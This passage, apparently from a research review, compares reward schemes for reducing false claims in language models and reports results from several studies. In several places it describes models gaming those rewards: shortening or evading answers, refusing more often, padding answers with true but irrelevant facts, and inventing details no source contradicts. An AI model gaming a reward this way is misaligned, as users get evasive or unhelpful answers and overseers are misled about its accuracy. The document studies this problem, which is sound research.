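|---|---|---|---|
| Number of true claims | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Share of claims that are true | 80% | 87.5% | 100% |
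| True claims minus false claims | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| True claims minus three times the false ones | 4 | 4 | 1 |

A rater who values detail picks A. A reward based on the share of claims that are true ranks B above A, but gives its highest score to the answer that says almost nothing.

The pressure towards short answers follows from the arithmetic. If an answer has F true claims out of T, adding one more claim with probability q of being true changes the expected share to

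(F + q) / (T + 1)

which is higher than F/T only when q is higher than F/T. Answer B would lose by adding a claim that is 85% likely to be true. Removing a claim that is less certain than the average raises the expected share, which then makes the next-weakest claim look worse. If nothing else in the training resists this, the answer shrinks to the few claims the model is surest of.

A fixed penalty for each false claim avoids the problem. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the model should then apply a confidence threshold to each claim, as it would to a short answer. If a true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses 3, the model should include only claims that are at least 75% likely to be true, regardless of how many other claims the answer contains.

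### From an answer to a score

Claim-level scoring usually has four steps. A language model splits the answer into short, self-contained claims. A search finds evidence about each one, and another model judges whether the evidence supports it. A formula then combines the verdicts into a reward or a ranking of two answers.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used this procedure to make preference pairs without human raters. One of their example biographies begins by calling Yo-Yo Ma a flutist born in Paris in 1951. Of the three claims in that sentence (the instrument, the place and the year), only the place is right, so the sentence would score one third. GPT-3.5 extracted the claims, and a small Llama model trained for fact-checking compared each with the relevant Wikipedia article.

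For each training prompt, Tian and colleagues sampled several answers from the model and compared every pair. They labeled the answer with the higher share of supported claims as preferred, then trained the model on the pairs with DPO. Ten biographies of one person give 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set yielded up to 13,320 pairs.

Another version used no documents. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and a Llama model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. This rewards claims on which the model's answers are consistent, whether or not the claims are true.

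### Biographies compared with medical questions

Tian and colleagues trained and tested models separately on biographies and on questions about common medical conditions, which makes their study unusually useful for comparing domains. The table shows the share of claims that failed the check. To pass, a medical claim had to be relevant to the question as well as true.

| Model | Biographies | Medical questions |
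|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Meta's RLHF chat version | 25.2% | 36.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, supervised fine-tuning only | 29.9% | 36.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO on claim-scored pairs | 10.5% | 21.7% |
| Meta's chat version, then DPO on claim-scored pairs | 16.9% | 31.8% |
| Llama 1 7B, supervised fine-tuning only | 43.2% | 37.0% |
| Llama 1 7B, DPO on claim-scored pairs | 18.8% | 29.3% |

The paper's headline result is that the new Llama 2 model's error rate was 58% lower in biographies and 40% lower in medical answers than that of Meta's chat version. The chat version had different training and had to handle every kind of request. When Tian and colleagues trained the chat version itself on the new pairs, its error rate fell by 33% in biographies and 13% in medical answers.

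The relative reductions also exaggerate the difference between biographies and medical answers. The error rate fell by 14.7 percentage points in both, and the relative reduction is larger for biographies only because the chat version made fewer errors there. The other comparisons show larger drops for biographies, especially with Llama 1, where the error rate fell by 24 points in biographies and 8 in medical answers.

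A check by human evaluators makes the comparison less certain still. For the two Llama 1 models, Tian and colleagues report these error rates from people and from FactScore:

| Subject and checker | Before | After | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, people | 41.8% | 15.4% | 26.4 |
| Biographies, FactScore | 33.1% | 7.9% | 25.2 |
| Medical questions, people | 33.8% | 16.2% | 17.6 |
| Medical questions, FactScore | 46.6% | 19.4% | 27.2 |

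Human evaluators and FactScore both found large improvements, so the models were not just exploiting FactScore. But FactScore missed errors in biographies and reported too many in medical answers. Biographies improved more according to the human evaluators, while medical answers improved slightly more according to FactScore. An automatic checker can therefore be right that answers improved but wrong about which subject improved more.

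The results support the conclusion that training on preference pairs scored for truth reduced errors in both subjects. They can't show that medicine is inherently harder to improve.

### Pairs that a model can learn from

Tian and colleagues compared answers that the model had written itself. In a small experiment with Llama 2 7B, Lin and colleagues found that this matters a great deal. They gave a copy of the pretrained model retrieved documents, which raised the share of true claims in its biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then trained the model to prefer these biographies to its own. When it wrote without documents afterwards, only 23.5% of its claims were true. When they instead trained it on pairs of its own biographies, ranked by FactScore, 41.6% were true.

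The better-informed biographies contained facts the model did not have. It could imitate their level of detail but not their accuracy, much as one would expect from Schulman's argument about supervised fine-tuning.

Lin and colleagues' method, FLAME, changes both stages of training. The model first sorts instructions into those that require facts, such as a brief history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For factual instructions, supervised fine-tuning uses answers sampled from the pretrained model instead of answers written by people.

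The DPO stage keeps the ordinary preference pairs and adds factual ones. For each factual instruction, a checker with access to documents scores several of the model's answers by their share of true claims, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair. Lin and colleagues drop the pair if the two answers' ratings for following the instruction differ by more than half a point on a five-point scale. This stops the factual pairs from teaching the model to be unhelpful.

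| Result for Llama 2 70B | Ordinary SFT and DPO | FLAME |
|---|---|---|
| True claims per biography | 24.6 | 25.9 |
| False claims per biography | 35.0 | 28.5 |
| Share true, biographies | 42.3% | 47.9% |
| Share true, users' factual requests | 41.6% | 48.7% |
| Share true, FAVA | 52.9% | 58.9% |

An AI judge preferred FLAME's answers to the ordinary model's 51% of the time, so the improvement did not visibly reduce general quality. When DPO used only the factual pairs and started from a model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the resulting model made fewer false claims, but the judge preferred its answers only 41% of the time.

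Even with FLAME, the model made more false claims than true ones in biographies, and more false claims than the pretrained model did. Much of the gain seems to come from matching the amount of detail to the model's knowledge. In one example, the ordinary DPO model wrote a detailed and largely wrong biography of the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, while the FLAME model wrote a shorter one. For the better-known actor Ji Sung, all versions gave detailed and mostly correct answers.

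### A reward for truth, detail and relevance

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to score fresh answers throughout training instead of relying on fixed preference pairs. VeriScore, which checks claims against Google search results, took about two minutes per answer, so they cut that to under five seconds to make this practical.

Their reward for a correctly formatted answer is

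F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if an AI judge picks the answer over one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The constant λ sets the weight of detail, and μ sets the weight of general quality and relevance.

The reward includes a relevance term because a model can game the other two terms. When Chen and colleagues asked an early version of their model who Leon Wildes was, it identified him as an immigration attorney, wrote that it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was nearly useless even though almost every claim in it was true.

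They trained Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of the reward and averaged the results over six sets of factual questions. In the last column, 50% means an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers as often as the original's.

| Reward | Share of claims true | True claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
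| Truth only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Truth and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Truth and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

According to the paper, a reward for truth alone makes answers shorter and less detailed, but in this table the truth-only model made more true claims than the original. The formula may partly explain this, because the 1 in the denominator means a single true claim scores only 0.5, compared with 0.76 for answer A and 0.78 for answer B in the earlier example. The 1 therefore stops the reward from favouring answers that say almost nothing, though the reward still favours B over A.

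The truth-only model's answers became less relevant. Rewarding detail reduced their relevance further, even though it raised both the share and the number of true claims. A developer who looked only at factual scores would have chosen the model with the least useful answers.

Chen and colleagues chose the version rewarded for truth and relevance as their main model, so their best-known result comes from a reward with no separate term for detail. Training with this reward reduced the share of unsupported claims from 55.0% to 31.9% and increased the number of true claims per answer by 23%.

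A DPO model trained on pairs ranked by their share of true claims did about as well on truth, at 67.8%, but the judge preferred it to the original only 37.8% of the time. The ranking ignored relevance, which probably explains much of the gap. All these results come from automatic checkers and AI judges, with no human evaluation.

### RLFH: rewarding each statement where it appears

A single score for a whole answer doesn't identify which sentence was wrong. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called reinforcement learning for hallucination (RLFH), which gives each statement a separate reward. (This group is not the one that studied how RLHF misleads evaluators.)

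The model being trained checks its own answers. It splits each answer into statements, compares them with Wikipedia and gives each one of five labels: correct, correct but hedged, vague, wrong but hedged, or wrong. "Vague" covers statements that the documents neither confirm nor refute. The model also rates how informative each statement is, from 1 to 5, so an important error is penalized more than a trivial one. The algorithm places the resulting reward at the token where the statement ends, so a good statement doesn't lose credit because of a bad one elsewhere.

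Each sentence also earns a reward that rises with the logarithm of the total informativeness of its statements. Useful content therefore earns credit, but each further statement adds less, which discourages both empty answers and padding.

Wen, Lou and colleagues trained on questions from HotpotQA and tested on three sets. Each cell shows the share of claims that were true, averaged over answers, followed by the share of questions answered.

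| Model | HotpotQA | SQuAD | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 65.2%, 99% | 77.7%, 98% | 48.7%, 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 71.4%, 100% | 78.6%, 100% | 55.8%, 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 63.4%, 93% | 81.3%, 97% | 46.7%, 73% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after | 65.1%, 90% | 83.0%, 96% | 52.3%, 59% |

The gains carried over from HotpotQA to biographies, but part of the improvement there came with more refusals. Qwen declined to write 41% of the biographies after training, up from 27%. Feedback on each statement worked better than one score per answer. Over the three sets, Llama averaged 68.6% with feedback on each statement and 64.7% with one score per answer, while Qwen averaged 66.8% and 65.1%.

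Using the model as its own judge removes the need for a second model, but Wen, Lou and colleagues warn that a model could mark its own errors as correct. The Wikipedia text limits this risk only if it covers the claim.

### Binary RAR: all or nothing

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* takes almost the opposite approach. Its Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR) gives an answer 1 point if a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds any. The checker reads the whole answer at once instead of splitting it into claims, which makes it two to four times as fast as VeriScore in the same set-up.

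Answers A and B would both score 0. The rule gives no credit for being mostly right, so a model can't raise its score by surrounding an error with safe statements. An "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it scores 1, the same as a correct answer.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with this reward and several alternatives. The long answers were biographies and descriptions of things users ask about. The short ones answered questions from PopQA and from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

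| Training | False claims, share of claims in long answers | Wrong answers, share of short questions | Chat quality (AlpacaEval) | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| DPO on claim-scored pairs | 58.7% | 68.5% | 39.6 | 58.1 |
| AI judge of general quality | 68.1% | 67.2% | 42.3 | 56.7 |
| VeriScore | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| Binary RAR | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 | 58.2 |

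Binary RAR reduced fabrication most on both kinds of question and had little effect on other skills, such as mathematics, programming and following instructions. The AI judge, the closest of these rewards to ordinary preference feedback, slightly improved chat quality but raised the share of false claims. It also raised that share with Qwen3-8B, from 61.9% to 65.4%.

Some of Binary RAR's advantage in the skill comparison could come from stopping training at the right time. The researchers stopped training if the score on any skill test fell by more than 10%, but they may not have applied this rule to the alternatives, since the larger model trained with VeriScore lost 23% on AlpacaEval.

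The model can also game the reward by making fewer claims. If each claim is independently 95% likely to be true, a 20-claim answer has a 36% chance of containing no errors, an eight-claim answer 66% and a single claim 95%. Once an answer has no errors, adding detail doesn't raise the reward, so the drift penalty has to keep answers from getting too short. When the researchers set the penalty too low, the model wrote short, uninformative answers. When the penalty was three times as strong, the answers stayed detailed.

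The pressure is greater in subjects a model knows poorly. At 80% accuracy per claim, only about 1% of 20-claim answers would be free of errors. Nearly all the answers that earn a reward would then be short or evasive.

### Effects on length and usefulness

A shorter answer isn't necessarily less informative. Binary RAR cut the number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of true claims barely changed. The table compares the methods' effects on biographies. For FLAME, "before" means a model trained with ordinary SFT and DPO, and for Tian and colleagues' method it means Meta's chat version.

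| Method and model | Share true, before and after | True claims, before and after | False claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-scored pairs, Llama 2 7B | 74.8%, 89.5% | 19.0, 17.1 | 6.4, 2.0 |
| FLAME, Llama 2 70B | 42.3%, 47.9% | 24.6, 25.9 | 35.0, 28.5 |
| Truth and relevance, Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9%, 47.1% | 10.3, 14.8 | – |
| RLFH, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7%, 55.8% | 17.6, 17.3 | 12.5, 11.0 |
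| Binary RAR, Qwen3-8B | 23.8%, 54.2% | 8.8, 8.6 | 21.2, 5.0 |

In every row with both counts, most of the improvement came from removing false claims rather than adding true ones. This is plausible because a reward doesn't give the model new facts. Removing false claims also differs from simply writing less, which probably explained much of the improvement in the HaluEval 2.0 experiment.

The methods can't be ranked from these rows because the checkers differ too much. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, appears twice, and before any extra training its share of true claims was 25.9% by one checker and 48.7% by another.

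Independent tests have been less favourable. When Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with Binary RAR, the share of false claims in biographies rose from 73.7% to 76.8%, whereas *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports a fall from 81.9% to 46.5%. Across five question sets, Binary RAR and a VeriScore reward each changed Qwen3-4B's share of true claims by less than half a percentage point. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share also stayed about the same, but the answers became considerably more detailed.

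Luo and colleagues used a different checker, based on GPT-5. They also had less reason to tune Binary RAR well, because they were comparing it with their own method. Their method teaches a model to label its reasoning steps as reliable or unreliable and to write its answer from the reliable ones. It raised Qwen3-8B's share of true claims from 60.2% to 70.8% but reduced coverage somewhat.

A reproduction study, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), reported similar trouble with Chen and colleagues' reward. The average reward rose by only 0.014 over 400 training steps. The published gains may therefore depend on training details that are hard to reproduce, so the reward formula alone may not be enough to achieve them.

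Several newer methods try to prevent gaming more directly. Wang and colleagues also found that models avoided errors by giving less information, and added countermeasures to their reward. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) rewards answers for covering a list of points written for each question. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) requires each part of an answer to be necessary and correct, to discourage the reverse problem of models padding answers to cover more points. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a checklist of facts with a length penalty and an ordinary preference reward model, which keeps the answers readable.

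### Where the evidence is thin

When a checker's documents don't cover a claim, the result depends on how the reward treats claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. FactScore and VeriScore count such a claim as an error, RLFH penalises it as vague, and Binary RAR does not penalise it.

Suppose that suitable evidence exists for a share e of the claims in a subject, and that the checker is always right when it has evidence. The chance that a claim passes is then:

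| Rule | True claim passes | False claim passes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence must support the claim | e | 0 | e |
| Evidence must not contradict the claim | 1 | 1 − e | e |

Under both rules, a true claim is more likely to pass than a false one by exactly e, so the reward separates true claims from false ones less well as evidence gets scarcer. If evidence exists for 30% of claims, the first rule rejects 70% of the true ones, which encourages the model to make fewer claims. The second rule accepts 70% of the false ones, so the model can keep inventing details that no document contradicts.

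Researchers often leave such questions out. Tian and colleagues chose only people and medical conditions with Wikipedia pages, and Wen, Lou and colleagues removed prompts without a Wikipedia page from both training and testing. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* dropped training prompts if a search found fewer than three usable documents. Leaving these questions out makes the reward more reliable, but the model gets no direct training on poorly documented questions, and tests built the same way can't show how it handles them.

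Tian and colleagues acknowledge that checking against references may not work in niche fields. This training probably protects least against false claims about local court rulings, small companies, rare diseases and people who are not famous, though none of these studies measured those topics separately. Law and medicine each include both well-documented and poorly documented questions, so a good average for either field could hide errors on the poorly documented ones.

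Training on well-documented topics might still help with other topics if caution carries over. RLFH's results are encouraging, but *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) found the opposite with Llama 3 8B. Preference pairs made from biographies improved the model's biographies, but nearly all the training methods did poorly on other kinds of factual questions.

Scoring claims by the model's own consistency needs no documents, but it gives the highest score to a false claim that the model repeats every time, and it works less well when the model's knowledge is poor. In Tian and colleagues' tests, training with these scores cut Llama 2's error rate by about half in biographies and about a fifth in medical answers, compared with supervised fine-tuning. The older Llama 1 made slightly more errors in medical answers after training than before (6.9 per answer, up from 6.3).
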